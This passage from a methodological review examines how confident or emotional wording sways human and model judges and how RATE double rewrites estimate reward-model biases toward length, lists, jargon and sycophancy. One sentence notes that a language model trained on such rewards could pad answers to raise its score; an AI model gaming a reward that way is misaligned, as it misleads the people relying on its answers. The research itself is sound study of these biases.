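| Neutral | 47.0% | 3.85 | 2.70 |
| Confident | 40.5% | 3.78 | 2.70 |

Confident wording made people less likely to report an error, but tone had no significant effect on agreement or trust. A careful reader should instead find more errors in the confident version, because the swapped words make its claims stronger, and a claim that something is definitely true is easier to get wrong than a claim that it might be.

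The percentages for each tone appear to include explanations with no deliberate error, because all of them are below the average for flawed explanations. Participants reported errors in 39% to 69% of the flawed explanations, depending on the type of flaw, with an average of 58% across the three types. Some of the drop may therefore come from fewer false alarms. However, the effect was strongest for omissions, which were also the hardest errors to notice.

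The two studies asked different questions, which may explain why Steyvers and colleagues found large shifts while Park and colleagues found no effect on trust. Participants in the earlier Steyvers study estimated the chance that a factual answer was correct, and an explicit "I am not sure" bears directly on that estimate. Park and colleagues asked people how much they agreed with a moral verdict, on which they could have their own opinion, and whether they would trust the system to make similar judgements. They also scattered the hedges through the reasoning, where they are easier to overlook than at the start.

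Whether hedging helps people also depends on which messages are hedged. *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026) added hedges to exactly the messages in which a model was wrong. People's acceptance of these messages fell from 59% to 34%, while their acceptance of correct messages barely changed. In another condition, the hedges followed the model's own uncertainty, and 13 of the 42 hedged messages were correct. Acceptance fell by 16 points on the errors the model flagged and by 18 points on correct messages, although neither drop was statistically significant. Poorly placed hedges may make people more sceptical in general without helping them find the mistakes.

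### Later evidence on length

Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, tested whether people trust an AI system more when it gives more reasoning. They asked 752 people to decide whether to hire fictional job candidates. Participants made a first decision alone, saw the AI system's recommendation, and then made a final decision. Some saw only the recommendation, while others also saw either one line of reasoning or three that led to the same conclusion.

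In the second half of the experiment, participants had a personality rating for each candidate, and the researchers told them that the AI system lacked it. Their final decisions matched the system's recommendation 77.3% of the time when they saw no reasoning, 81.3% with brief reasoning and 81.7% with extensive reasoning. Both kinds of reasoning increased agreement, but the difference between them was not significant, even though the extensive version was longer and gave three arguments instead of one. This fits the first-round results for GPT-3.5, where shortening an explanation made little difference.

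Participants who saw the AI system's reasoning agreed with it more, but they made less use of the personality rating, which they knew the system didn't have. The rating improved their accuracy by 18.2 percentage points when they saw no reasoning, 16.2 points when they saw brief reasoning and 15.0 points when they saw extensive reasoning.

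## Political arguments with emotion added or removed

The questions in Steyvers and colleagues' experiments had correct answers, so the researchers could tell when confident wording misled people. Policy questions often have no agreed answer, and an appeal to emotion can be part of the case for a policy. In *Do Emotions Really Affect Argument Convincingness?*, Chen and Eger (2025) had GPT-4o rewrite real arguments, many from parliamentary debates, to make them more or less emotional. People and language models then judged how convincing the arguments were.

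The rewrites are meant to change how strongly readers feel an emotion, whether anger, pity or joy. Earlier work had found a weak correlation between emotional appeal and convincingness but had not isolated the effect of emotion.

### The anchor design

Each test begins with two real arguments for the same side of the same question. Argument E appeals to emotion, and argument N is more neutral. GPT-4o writes a calmer version of E and a more emotional version of N, which gives four pairs to judge:

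| Pair | What changes |
|---|---|
| E and N | Nothing (the anchor) |
| Calmer E and N | E loses emotion |
| E and more emotional N | N gains emotion |
| Calmer E and more emotional N | E loses emotion and N gains it |

Readers choose the argument they find more convincing, or call the two equal. Both arguments take the same side, so a reader's opinion on the issue should matter less. Chen and Eger then count how often the rankings of the three rewritten pairs differ from the ranking of the anchor.

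Every rewritten pair shifts the balance of emotion from E towards N. If emotion makes arguments more convincing, N should gain on E:

| Ranking of E and N | Ranking after the rewrite | Effect of emotion |
|---|---|---|
| E ahead | Equal, or N ahead | Positive |
| Equal | N ahead | Positive |
| Equal | E ahead | Negative |
| N ahead | Equal, or E ahead | Negative |
| Any | The same | None recorded |

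The rate for each category is an average over all n tests:

Rate = (1/n) × Σ (Cᵢ ÷ 3)

Cᵢ is the number of rewritten pairs in test i that fall into the category. If a reader keeps the same ranking for two pairs and moves towards the more emotional argument in the third, the test counts as 67% unchanged, 33% positive and 0% negative.

Readers compare E and the calmer E separately with N, never with each other. Someone who saw the two side by side would notice that they differ mainly in emotion, and might answer based on whether they think emotion ought to persuade. Separate comparisons make the edit less obvious but don't hide it completely, because each reader judged all four pairs of a test within a batch of 20 and so saw both versions of each argument.

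The design also makes the measure coarse. If a reader finds E far more convincing than N, the calmer version of E can be much less convincing than the original and still rank above N. An unchanged ranking is therefore weak evidence that emotion had no effect.

### Making and checking the rewrites

Chen and Eger built 250 tests, 50 from each of five sources, with 1,000 pairs in all. Three sources are parliamentary debates: British ones on bills about animals and family leave; British ones on wars, refugees and migration; and German ones on similar subjects. The other two are an English online debate portal and a German research collection of arguments for simple statements, such as that sharks can get cancer. The arguments average about six sentences.

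GPT-4o rephrased each argument with or without emotion, using prompts that required the same stance and topic and a similar style and length. The prompts didn't explicitly require it to keep every claim or piece of evidence. A classifier, also built on GPT-4o, then labelled the rewrite as emotional or not. If the label didn't match the intended tone, GPT-4o tried again, for up to five rounds. This process checked the tone of the rewrites but not whether they had lost content.

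To check whether the content stayed the same, three crowdworkers compared each of 50 rewrites with its original. The average rating was 4.5 out of 5, where 4 means the same claims with minor differences in content and 5 means identical content in a different tone. Chen and Eger conclude that the rewrites preserve the main message. But with that average, half of the rewrites could have minor differences in content, and a minor difference can change which argument ranks higher when two are close.

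Two tests that they print in full contain changes of substance. One is about whether the public supports Britain's aid for Ukrainian refugees, and the other is about whether sharks can get cancer:

| Rewrite | Original | New version | What the edit changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calmer E (Ukraine) | "millions in donations" | "financial contributions" | The evidence: the donations lose their size |
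| Calmer E (Ukraine) | Public support has been remarkable | (nothing) | The conclusion: it disappears |
| More emotional N (Ukraine) | "keep upping the ante" | "stop at nothing" | The claim: the commitment becomes unlimited |
| More emotional N (sharks) | Scientists have found cancer in sharks | (nothing) | The evidence: the most direct support disappears |
| More emotional N (sharks) | "sharks" | Sharks, the kings of the oceans | Presentation only |

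The calmer Ukraine argument is also about half as long as the original, at 70 words instead of 136.

Chen and Eger use the Ukraine test to illustrate emotion helping an argument, and the shark test to illustrate emotion hurting one. But the calm version lost evidence in the Ukraine test and the emotional version lost it in the shark test, which could explain both results. Two examples can't show how common such losses are, but they show that losses can occur even when the average is 4.5.

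For the manipulation check, readers also chose which argument in each pair evoked stronger emotions in them. Chen and Eger turned the majority answers into scores that are higher for texts that win more of these comparisons. An original and its rewrite face the same two opponents, so the difference between their scores shows how far the rewrite changed what readers felt:

| Source | Change after calming E | Change after adding emotion to N |
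|---|---|---|
| British debates on bills | −0.36 | +0.48 |
| British debates on war and migration | −0.36 | +0.32 |
| German debates | −0.70 | +0.44 |
| English debate portal | −0.12 | +0.48 |
| German research collection | −0.08 | +0.68 |

All ten changes go in the intended direction. But the calmer rewrites in the German research collection hardly changed how readers felt, so the results there mostly reflect added emotion.

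Language models may add emotion more easily than they remove it. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reports that when models made general revisions to argumentative essays, they increased positive language by 37–54% and negative language by 24–38%, while human revisions changed little. Chen and Eger had no paraphrase control. This finding suggests that one would need its own emotion check, because an ordinary paraphrase can also add emotion.

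### How people ranked the arguments

Five people, a mix of students and crowdworkers, judged each batch. Their rankings stayed the same in about 54% to 62% of cases, depending on the source. In the parliamentary debates, positive changes outnumbered negative ones by an average of 8 percentage points. On the debate portal, both rates were about 18%. In the German research collection, emotion hurt more often than it helped, with 30% negative changes and 14% positive ones. Chen and Eger suggest that many topics in this collection call for factual evidence, which makes emotion less useful.

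The benefit in parliamentary debates was uneven. In the British debates on war and migration, 56% of rankings stayed the same and 25% changed positively, leaving about 19% that changed negatively. In the German debates, 60% stayed the same and 20% changed positively, leaving about 20% that changed negatively. Chen and Eger report that positive changes also outnumbered negative ones in the German debates, but by these rounded figures the margin was very small.

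They conclude that in more than half of cases, emotion doesn't influence people's judgements. The unchanged rankings can't support a precise estimate, partly because the measure is coarse. Also, nobody judged the same unchanged pair twice, so the experiment doesn't show how much rankings vary by chance.

The noise floor could be high. At least three of the five readers gave the same answer on 78% of pairs, but if all five had chosen at random among the three answers, that would still have happened on about 63% of pairs. Disagreement between readers doesn't prove that each reader is inconsistent, but it suggests that many of these choices were close.

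*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) measured consistency directly by having ten people compare pairs of chatbot answers and judge 75 of the same pairs again three days later. They preferred the same answer only 68% of the time. If Chen and Eger's readers were equally inconsistent, most of the changed rankings in their experiment would have occurred without any rewriting. The comparison is rough because the sample is small and people who judge related pairs in one batch can remember their earlier answers.

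Group judgments are more stable than individual ones. In *Automatic Argument Quality Assessment*, Toledo, Gretz and colleagues (2019) had crowdworkers judge 500 pairs of arguments again after a few months. The share of workers who preferred a given argument was similar both times, with a correlation of 0.81. But they had kept only pairs with a fairly clear winner, and each share came from about 16 people, whereas Chen and Eger calculated their rates from individual readers. Chen and Eger did not report whether those readers agreed with themselves over time, and Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues found in *Consistency is Key*, a review of language processing research, that authors rarely do.

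The difference between the positive and negative rates is more informative than the share of unchanged rankings. Suppose emotion has no effect, but readers change their minds on 40% of pairs when they judge them again. Random changes would favour E as often as N, so 60% of rankings would be unchanged, 20% positive and 20% negative, close to the figures for the German debates. Subtracting the negative rate from the positive rate cancels this noise and leaves a modest average benefit from emotion in parliamentary arguments and a 16-point disadvantage in the German research collection.

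Even these differences are less certain than the number of judgements suggests. All three rewritten pairs in a test share one anchor, so a single careless answer about it can produce three changed rankings. A difference near zero, as on the debate portal, could also mean that emotion helped some arguments and hurt others.

Subtraction also doesn't remove every side effect of rewriting. If readers like GPT-4o's prose, they will favour both the calmer E and the more emotional N. The first preference counts against emotion and the second counts for it, so the effects should roughly cancel. But if calmer versions tend to be shorter or to lose evidence, as in the Ukraine test, the bias always favours emotion. Separate results for arguments made calmer and arguments made more emotional would help to detect such side effects, but Chen and Eger report only the combined rates.

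### Language models as judges

Chen and Eger gave the same pairs to 11 language models, from a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters to GPT-4o. They ran each model five times with each of three prompts and used the majority answer to reduce noise. Most of the models showed a pattern similar to the human readers'. Their rankings stayed the same in about 48% to 68% of cases, and emotion helped more often than it hurt for every model except Qwen2.5-7B.

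With one prompt, negative changes became more common than positive ones for GPT-3.5 and the smallest Qwen model. That prompt included a sample answer that criticised an argument for its logical fallacies, which may have encouraged these models to treat emotion as a fallacy.

Models and people can produce similar totals while responding to different arguments, so Chen and Eger compared them case by case. They tested how well each model predicted the majority human ranking of a pair, and whether emotion had a positive, negative or no effect. They scored the predictions with macro F1, which measures accuracy on each of the three possible answers, weighted equally. A perfect score is 1, and random guessing gives about a third. They summarise the scores as 0.32 to 0.49, though their full results go as low as 0.27. GPT-4o scored 0.49 for ranking English arguments but 0.41 for predicting the effect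 of emotion on them.

Part of the shortfall comes from disagreement among the human readers. When five readers are nearly evenly split, a sixth person would also have trouble predicting the majority. Without a human score on the same test, we can't tell how much of the shortfall reflects a real difference between people and models.

The order of the arguments may also have influenced the models, as Chen and Eger don't report swapping it in the emotion experiment. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two OpenAI models compare the same pairs of answers 50 times each. GPT-4o-mini, which was also a judge in the emotion experiment, favoured the answer it saw first on 72% of questions.

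Newer models also agree poorly with people on individual cases. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.5, on replies from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and acknowledge replies that change their minds. The models played the role of the original poster. Their agreement with the real posters, measured by Cohen's kappa, ranged from 0.079 to 0.178, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The models agreed considerably more with one another than with the posters.

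Replies that relied only on emotion persuaded 42% of the posters but, on average, 24% of the models. This difference is based on about 60 replies, and the researchers compared existing replies instead of rewriting them, so other features of the emotional replies may have caused the gap.

### When emotion is a reason

Judges shouldn't always ignore emotion. Chen, Greschner and colleagues (2025), in *Emotionally Charged, Logically Blurred*, note that emotions can be justified, as when someone is afraid because the house is burning. One speaker in the British debates objected that the law treats the theft of a pet like the theft of a phone and ignores the trauma to its owner. The owner's distress is part of the harm, so it is a reason for a tougher law. A calmer rewrite preserves this argument only if it still states how serious the distress is.

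In contrast, sadness about sharks is not evidence that they get cancer. Readers who value emotion in the pet debate and discount it in the shark debate may be judging both arguments well. We can't use the positive and negative rates to tell this kind of judgement from bias, and Chen and Eger acknowledge that they didn't distinguish justified emotions from unjustified ones.

Chen, Greschner and colleagues added emotion to arguments that were already fallacious, a case in which it should not help. Language models turned 200 short arguments into 800 emotional versions, using loaded words, vivid imagery or personal stories. In an earlier check, such rewrites had usually preserved the faulty reasoning. Three people chose each argument's type of fallacy from a list and rated how convincing it was.

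The emotional versions were rated only 0.04 standard deviations more convincing than the originals, but people were worse at identifying the fallacies in them, with an average F1 score 14.5% lower. The convincingness ratings had little room to fall, however, since 59% were already at the lowest of five levels. Park and colleagues similarly found that confident wording made people report fewer errors without changing their agreement.

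Some of these rewrites also changed the argument. In one example, a model replaced "don't like" with "hate" in a claim that people who don't like K-pop are racist, which makes the claim apply to fewer people. In another, a model added a personal story about capturing "compelling evidence" in a haunted hotel to an argument for the paranormal. Versions with personal stories got the highest average convincingness ratings, perhaps partly because such stories can add evidence as well as emotion.

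## Rewriting twice to separate an attribute from the rewriter's side effects

When GPT-4o made an argument calmer, it also rewrote the argument in its own style, and Chen and Eger had no direct way to separate the two changes. This problem is easier to study with reward models because they can score thousands of rewrites for little money. They also normally give an unchanged text the same score each time, so most of the error comes from the rewriting.

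Reber and colleagues designed RATE (Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimators) for this setting. In RATE, a first rewrite changes one attribute of a text, a second rewrite changes that attribute back, and the scores of the two rewrites are compared. The original text's score is not used.

### Three estimators

W is 1 if a text has the target attribute and 0 if it doesn't. R(y) is the reward model's score for text y, Re(y, 1) is a rewrite of y that has the attribute, and Re(y, 0) is a rewrite that lacks it.

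The naive estimator uses only the original texts:

Naive estimate = (mean R(y) where W = 1) − (mean R(y) where W = 0)

This difference is confounded by anything that tends to accompany the attribute. The other two estimators calculate a difference for each text and then average the differences:

| Estimator | Text that has the attribute | Text that lacks the attribute |
|---|---|---|
| Single rewrite | R(y) − R(Re(y, 0)) | R(Re(y, 1)) − R(y) |
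| Double rewrite (RATE) | R(Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − R(Re(y, 0)) | R(Re(y, 1)) − R(Re(Re(y, 1), 0)) |

Each entry is the score of the version with the attribute minus that of the version without it. The single-rewrite estimator compares an original with its rewrite, while RATE compares the first rewrite with the second. The average for texts that started with the attribute estimates the effect of removing it, and the average for the other texts estimates the effect of adding it. RATE's overall estimate is the average of the two, weighted by the number of texts in each group.

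### Two film reviews

To test the method, Reber and colleagues estimated how much a reward model's score depends on whether a film review starts with a vowel. The true effect should be close to zero. They then added typos only to reviews that start with a vowel, and had GPT-4o change the opening letter.

In one example, 30% of the words have typos. The review begins "It wsa great to see smoe of my favorite stasr". GPT-4o's first rewrite begins "Great to see some of my favorite stars", and its second begins "It was great to see". GPT-4o corrected the typos in the first rewrite without being asked, and they didn't come back. A second review starts with a consonant and has no added typos. The reward model, FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1, gave these scores, where a less negative number is better:

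| Version | Starts with a vowel, typos added | Starts with a consonant, no typos added |
|---|---|---|
| Original | −7.6 | −5.2 |
| Rewrite | −5.6 | −5.2 |
| Rewrite of the rewrite | −5.6 | −5.1 |

The three estimators give different answers:

| Estimator | First review | Second review | Estimated effect of a vowel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | | | −7.6 − (−5.2) = −2.4 |
| Single rewrite | −7.6 − (−5.6) = −2.0 | −5.2 − (−5.2) = 0 | −1.0 |
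| RATE | −5.6 − (−5.6) = 0 | −5.2 − (−5.1) = −0.1 | −0.05 |

The single-rewrite estimator counts the benefit of correcting the typos as a penalty for starting with a vowel. Its error is about half that of the naive estimator because only one of the two reviews had typos to correct.

GPT-4o also changed a fact in the second review. The reviewer's "My girlfriend" became "An ex-girlfriend" in the first rewrite and "My ex-girlfriend" in the second. This change could distort a comparison with the original, but not RATE's comparison, because both rewrites contain it.

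### Why the errors cancel

In the argument for RATE, a text has three kinds of features: the target attribute W, features Z that rewriting doesn't change (such as topic and language), and incidental features ξ that rewriting may change (such as spelling and punctuation). The argument depends on two assumptions.

The first is that the incidental features add to the score separately from everything else:

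R = A(W, Z) + B(ξ)

Under this assumption, correcting a typo adds the same number of points to a long answer as to a short one. The second assumption is that the rewriter is equally likely to make any given incidental change whether it adds or removes the attribute.

Take a text that starts with the attribute. The first rewrite removes the attribute and has incidental features ξ₁. The second restores the attribute and has incidental features ξ₂. The difference in their scores is

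[A(1, Z) − A(0, Z)] + [B(ξ₂) − B(ξ₁)]

The first bracket is the effect of the attribute. The second averages to zero over many texts because ξ₁ and ξ₂ come from the same distribution. In the single-rewrite estimator, the original's incidental features, such as typos, replace ξ₂. These come from a person and may follow a different distribution from the rewriter's, so the second bracket need not average to zero.

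The errors cancel only on average, so the difference for any one text can still be wrong. If the texts are sampled independently, the typical error in the average difference shrinks with the square root of the number of texts, so halving it takes four times as many. Rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice cost Reber and colleagues about $60, so using more texts is affordable.

Both assumptions can fail. A reward model might penalise typos more heavily in a formal answer than in a casual one, which would violate the first assumption. RATE would then measure the effect of formality in GPT-4o's tidy prose, which could differ from its effect in the original texts.

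The second assumption implies that rewriting a text twice has no more side effects than rewriting it once. That is plausible for typos, which GPT-4o tends to correct on the first pass, but less so for general polish. Suppose the extra polish from a second pass raises a text's score by half a point. RATE's estimate will then be half a point too high for texts that started with the attribute and half a point too low for the others. These errors cancel in the overall average if the groups are the same size, but the separate estimates for adding and removing the attribute will both be wrong.

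### Tests with a known answer

In the full vowel test, Reber and colleagues gradually increased the share of misspelled words. The naive and single-rewrite estimates became more and more negative, while RATE's estimate stayed near zero.

This shows that RATE can remove the effect of typos, but not that it can detect a real effect. A rewriter that never changed the opening letter would also produce an estimate near zero, and some of the rewrites did fail in this way. GPT-4o was supposed to make the reviews start with a consonant, but among the ten examples printed in the paper, it changed "In the tilte" to "In the title" and "Up until" to "Until".

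A second test replaced the reward model with a sentiment classifier, which estimates how likely a text is to be positive. The length of a film review should make little difference to the classifier's output. The researchers assembled several sets of about 9,000 reviews. In the first set, positive and negative reviews were equally likely to be long. In the last, every positive review was long and every negative one was short.

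The naive estimate of the effect of length varied greatly from set to set. Both rewriting methods gave estimates near zero, although the single-rewrite estimate grew more negative as length and sentiment became more closely linked. One rewrite removed most of the error because GPT-4o could change a review's length without changing its sentiment.

The third test used helpfulness, an attribute that should raise the score. HelpSteer is a collection of chatbot answers that people have rated for qualities such as helpfulness and complexity. Reber and colleagues selected about 5,100 answers at a time, making helpful answers more likely to be complex in some selections than in others. The effect of helpfulness should be the same in every selection. The naive estimate grew as the link between the two qualities got stronger, while both rewriting methods gave nearly constant estimates, with RATE's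 varying less. Nobody knows the true size of the effect, so the test shows that RATE's estimate is stable but not that it is accurate.

### Length in real reward models

Reber and colleagues then applied the naive method and RATE to three widely used reward models: FsfairX, ArmoRM and one from the company NCSOFT. They standardised each effect by dividing the difference in scores by the scores' spread. The naive estimates were much larger than RATE's for length, complexity and helpfulness, and smaller for sentiment. Much of the apparent reward for long answers therefore seems to come from other features that long answers tend to have.

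A few of the individual scores show how this happens. The paper includes ArmoRM's scores for eight randomly chosen answers from ELI5, a collection of explanations that people wrote on Reddit. Applying the three estimators to these scores gives the following effects of length:

| Answers | Naive | Single rewrite | RATE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four short originals | | +0.029 | +0.004 |
| Four long originals | | +0.009 | 0.000 |
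| All eight | +0.014 | +0.019 | +0.002 |

The original scores range from about 0.08 to 0.14, so an effect of 0.019 would be considerable and one of 0.002 would be small. The longer version scores higher for all eight answers in the single-rewrite comparison, but for only five under RATE, with the shorter version scoring higher for the other three. Eight answers are too few to estimate the effect of length on ArmoRM, but they show that rewriting can raise a score through changes other than length. One of the short originals is a casual answer about video games, written without capital letters. Its score rose from 0.117 to 0.155 when GPT-4o lengthened it and fell only to 0.147 when GPT-4o shortened it again, so about four fifths of the gain remained without the extra length.

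Overestimating a bias can also make a correction look more successful than it is. NCSOFT designed its reward model to fix several suspected biases in FsfairX, including a preference for length. According to RATE, the improvement on length is smaller than it appears in the naive comparison, and the new model may penalise complexity.

Later work still finds that reward models score longer answers higher. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports correlations of about 0.27 to 0.37 between length and score on a standard set of test questions. This is compatible with RATE's small effects because a correlation, like the naive estimate, includes the reward for everything that tends to accompany length.

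The distinction matters to developers because some of those accompanying features may be worth rewarding. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) describes earlier research in which two methods of weakening the link between length and reward also made reward models worse at predicting human preferences. The models' failure rate more than doubled on questions where people preferred the longer answer.

RATE measures how much a reward model's score changes with an attribute of the text, such as length. Reber and colleagues caution that it is unclear how this sensitivity will affect a language model trained on those scores. Even a small reward for length could matter if adding words is the easiest way for the language model to raise its score.

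### When length brings detail

RATE removes a side effect only if both rewrites share it. If GPT-4o always adds detail when it lengthens an answer and cuts detail when it shortens one, the longer version will have more detail, and RATE will count the reward for detail as a reward for length.

Suppose a reward model is indifferent to length but gives an extra point for a useful example and takes one off for typos. GPT-4o lengthens a short answer and then shortens it again:

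| What GPT-4o does | Original | Longer | Shorter again | RATE's estimate for length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrects the typos for good | 4 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Adds an example, then keeps it | 5 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Adds an example, then cuts it | 5 | 6 | 5 | +1 |

The true effect of length is zero in every row. In the last row, the rewriter adds the example when lengthening a text and removes it when shortening one, which violates the assumption that off-target changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite. Adding more texts would make the estimate more precise but would not remove this bias.

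GPT-4o cannot literally follow the instruction to make an answer longer but "change *nothing* else", because the extra words have to say something. In one ELI5 example, a short answer lists the advantages of solid-state drives, beginning with "Smaller form factors available". The longer version spells out the abbreviation SSD and explains that the drives come in various sizes. When GPT-4o shortens the answer again, it keeps some of the explanation and adds a comparison with hard drives. The original scores 0.134, the longer version 0.174 and the reshortened version 0.163. RATE therefore attributes 0.010 to length, but any explanation that GPT-4o added and then cut could account for part of that.

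Length and detail also tend to go together in the criteria developers use to reward answers. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites a training setup in which 90.2% of the weight was on criteria for what an answer should include. Longer answers to the same question met more of these criteria, but length was not linked to meeting the criteria for what an answer should avoid.

*Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language* (2024) analyses this kind of error as omitted-variable bias. To isolate the effect of one feature, a researcher has to account for the rest of the text, and leaving out something relevant can bias the estimate. When the feature is length, the omitted variable is detail. A researcher could count the claims and examples in each version, then compare pairs that differ in length but not in those counts.

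Whether measuring the combined effect is a mistake depends on what the estimate is for. *Text-Transport* focuses on natural effects because features that nearly always occur together can be hard to interpret separately. A developer who wants to know what will happen if a chatbot writes fuller answers may want to measure how length and detail together affect the reward. But the combined estimate can't show whether a reward model gives padded answers higher scores.

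A more specific rewriting instruction can help because, as Reber and colleagues acknowledge, its wording partly defines the attribute. An answer can become longer through repetition, wordier phrasing or new examples, and a reward model may respond differently to each. *Compared to What?* (2026) lists three remedies for a treatment that comes in several versions: define it more narrowly, show that the effect is stable across versions, or find conditions under which an average across versions is still meaningful. For length, the narrower definition could be repetition with no new points. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), which applies RATE to five attributes, instructs the rewriting model to keep the length roughly the same when it makes a vague answer specific again.

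### Information that a second rewrite cannot restore

The second rewrite starts from the first, not the original, so it can't recover information that the first removed. For example, when GPT-4o was told to make a HelpSteer answer about anxiety treatments less helpful, it reduced the answer to "There are pills and talking." When told to make that version helpful, it wrote a request for more details about what the user needed. The original scored 0.164, the first rewrite 0.047 and the second 0.040.

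For this answer, the single-rewrite estimate of the effect of helpfulness is +0.117, and RATE's is −0.007. RATE's estimate is less believable because its calculation counts the second rewrite as helpful when it isn't, which pulls the estimate towards zero.

Failures like this could also explain part of the gap between the naive estimates and RATE's. The gap for helpfulness could mean that the naive method was measuring other qualities of helpful answers, or that GPT-4o could not make answers helpful again after stripping out their content. To help distinguish these explanations, people could rate the helpfulness of both rewrites without knowing which was which, as a manipulation check on the second.

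Length is easier to restore than helpfulness, but the restored text may not be equivalent. One long ELI5 answer mentions the better design of Digg, an older website. GPT-4o shortened the answer, then lengthened it again partly by adding that the move from one platform to another was "quite a journey". The original scored 0.137, the shortened version 0.113 and the re-lengthened version 0.110. If shortening removes detail and lengthening puts back padding, RATE measures the effect of padding. For answers that started short, it may instead measure the effect of added detail. The overall estimate mixes the two, so it could be higher or lower than the effect of the kind of length the researcher wants to study.

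Some attributes can't change without changing the claim. Reber and colleagues' sentiment rewrites turn "the worst movie" into "the best movie", which reverses the reviewer's verdict. In another example, a chatbot lists what a degree in criminal justice "is able to" do for a graduate, and the negative version lists what it is "unable to" do. The reward model scored the original 0.107, the negative version 0.039 and the restored version 0.109. RATE's estimate of the effect of positive sentiment here is +0.070, close to the single-rewrite estimate of +0.068, because each rewrite reverses the claim along with the sentiment. The reward model may have scored the negative version lower only because its answer was wrong.

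Sometimes the attribute doesn't apply to the text. In one example, a chatbot asks whether the user wants to fold clothes so that they are all the same size. The question has no clear sentiment, and after two rewrites it contained the phrase "annoyingly the same size". Reber and colleagues looked for such cases by reading samples, and used only data sets where the attribute consistently made sense. They also judged by reading whether the rest of the text had stayed the same, which they acknowledge is subjective.

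### Other ways to handle imperfect rewrites

Even careful readers can miss errors that look natural. *LIBERTy* (2026) argues that language models' rewrites do well in many tests because the tests compare them with people's rewrites. Both people and models tend to make small, local edits, so a close match shows only that the model edits like a person, not that the edit reproduces a real causal effect. *LIBERTy* instead uses texts from a known causal process, in which researchers can change one variable and let its consequences follow. Explanations that relied on models' rewrites failed this harder test because the edits reflected the models' own assumptions about what should change.

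This criticism applies most directly to studies of natural effects. An unhappy customer might describe different events from a happy one, as well as use harsher words, and a minimal edit would miss the change in events. To measure an isolated effect, the rewrite should leave the events unchanged. *LIBERTy* therefore makes it more important to decide which effect a rewrite should capture before judging whether it succeeded.

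*Compared to What?* suggests using a paraphrase control to test whether changing the attribute has a larger effect than harmless rewording. For length, this doesn't require a second rewrite to restore the original length. But it shares RATE's main weakness, because an ordinary paraphrase adds no detail. If a longer rewrite adds useful detail, the benefit will still look like an effect of length.

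*VoirDire*, a method for combining the verdicts of several language-model judges, treats the difference between an original and its rewrite as the sum of the intended change and three errors: accidental changes to the content being judged, other unintended changes, and noise in the judge's verdicts. It derives a limit on how far these errors can distort its estimate of the features that sway the judges. The limit is tighter when the errors are small compared with the intended effect.

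Better rewrites would have fewer side effects to correct. *RewardExplainer* (2026) first has a model decide whether the attribute applies to an answer and find the passages that show it, then uses those passages to guide the edit. The paper compares this method with a direct instruction to add or remove the attribute and with random edits, using 50 pairs of answers. Two models scored each rewrite from 1 to 10 on how well it changed the attribute and preserved everything else. One of them, GPT-5-mini, had also written the rewrites, so it may have been lenient towards its own habits.

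Side effects matter even more when developers train reward models on rewrites. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) uses language models to write versions of answers that are worse in one respect, such as accuracy, and trains a reward model to prefer the better version. The paper calls these rewrites imperfect approximations because producing a true counterfactual text is intractable. If the worse versions also tend to be tidier than the originals, the reward model could learn to give tidy prose lower scores.

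## Padded, listed, technical and vague answers judged by people and models

A reward model that scores longer answers higher is working as intended if people prefer them too. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues tested whether models' preferences match people's. They used RATE's double rewrites to make pairs of chatbot answers, then gave the same pairs to people, four reward models and three language model evaluators.

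### Five attributes

There were 100 questions for each attribute:

| Attribute | What the restyled answer has more of | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Words | Real questions from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots |
| Structure | Lists and similar formatting | As for length |
| Jargon | Technical terms | As for length |
| Sycophancy | Agreement with the user | Generated questions that express an opinion, such as whether modern art is "just lazy" |
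| Vagueness | Broad statements without detail | 78 questions about language-processing research, plus 22 generated ones |

GPT-4o wrote an ordinary answer to each question and then rewrote it twice. The judges compared the two rewrites, one with more of the attribute (the restyled version) and one with less (the plain version).

Three people judged each pair. For the first four attributes, they were crowdworkers in the United States and Britain, who chose the better answer or called a tie and briefly explained why. The vagueness pairs answered questions about language processing that required expertise, so the researchers judged those themselves. They already considered a preference for vague answers to scientific questions a clear flaw, and vague answers are easy to recognise. The human verdicts on vagueness are therefore not independent of the researchers' expectations.

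The reward models had between 2 and 27 billion parameters and were all trained on Skywork, a large collection of preference data. The evaluators were Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which chose the better of the two answers.

### Skew and miscalibration

The researchers calculated two rates for each attribute:

Skew = (pairs in which the judge prefers the restyled version) ÷ (all pairs)

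Miscalibration = (pairs in which the model and the human majority disagree) ÷ (all pairs)

Miscalibration usually means a mismatch between confidence and accuracy, but here it means disagreement with people. Suppose a model and a group of people judge five pairs in which one answer has padding:

| Pair | Model prefers | Most people prefer | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Padded | Padded | No |
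| 2 | Padded | Plain | Yes |
| 3 | Padded | Plain | Yes |
| 4 | Plain | Plain | No |
| 5 | Plain | Padded | Yes |

The model's skew is 60% (3/5) and the people's is 40% (2/5). Miscalibration is 60% (3/5), larger than the 20-point gap in skew, because the model and the people mostly chose the padded answer in different pairs.

Like other preference rates, skew doesn't measure the size of a preference. A reward model that adds two points to 60 lists and takes two points off the other 40 has a skew of only 60%, though lists affect its scores a lot. *Reward Bias Substitution* points out that two reward models can rank every pair of answers identically and still produce different language models, because training also depends on how far apart the scores are. Skew therefore can't predict how strongly a reward model will push a chatbot towards lists.

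### What people and reward models preferred

These are the results for the reward models, averaged over all four, in percent:

| Attribute | People's skew | Reward models' skew | Miscalibration | Miscalibration expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | 89.5 | 89.5 | About 15 | 19 |
| Length | 33.7 | 60.1 | 44 or less | 53 |
| Sycophancy | About 50 | Slightly lower | 41 | 50 |
| Jargon | 20.9 | 47.5 | Over 50 | 49 |
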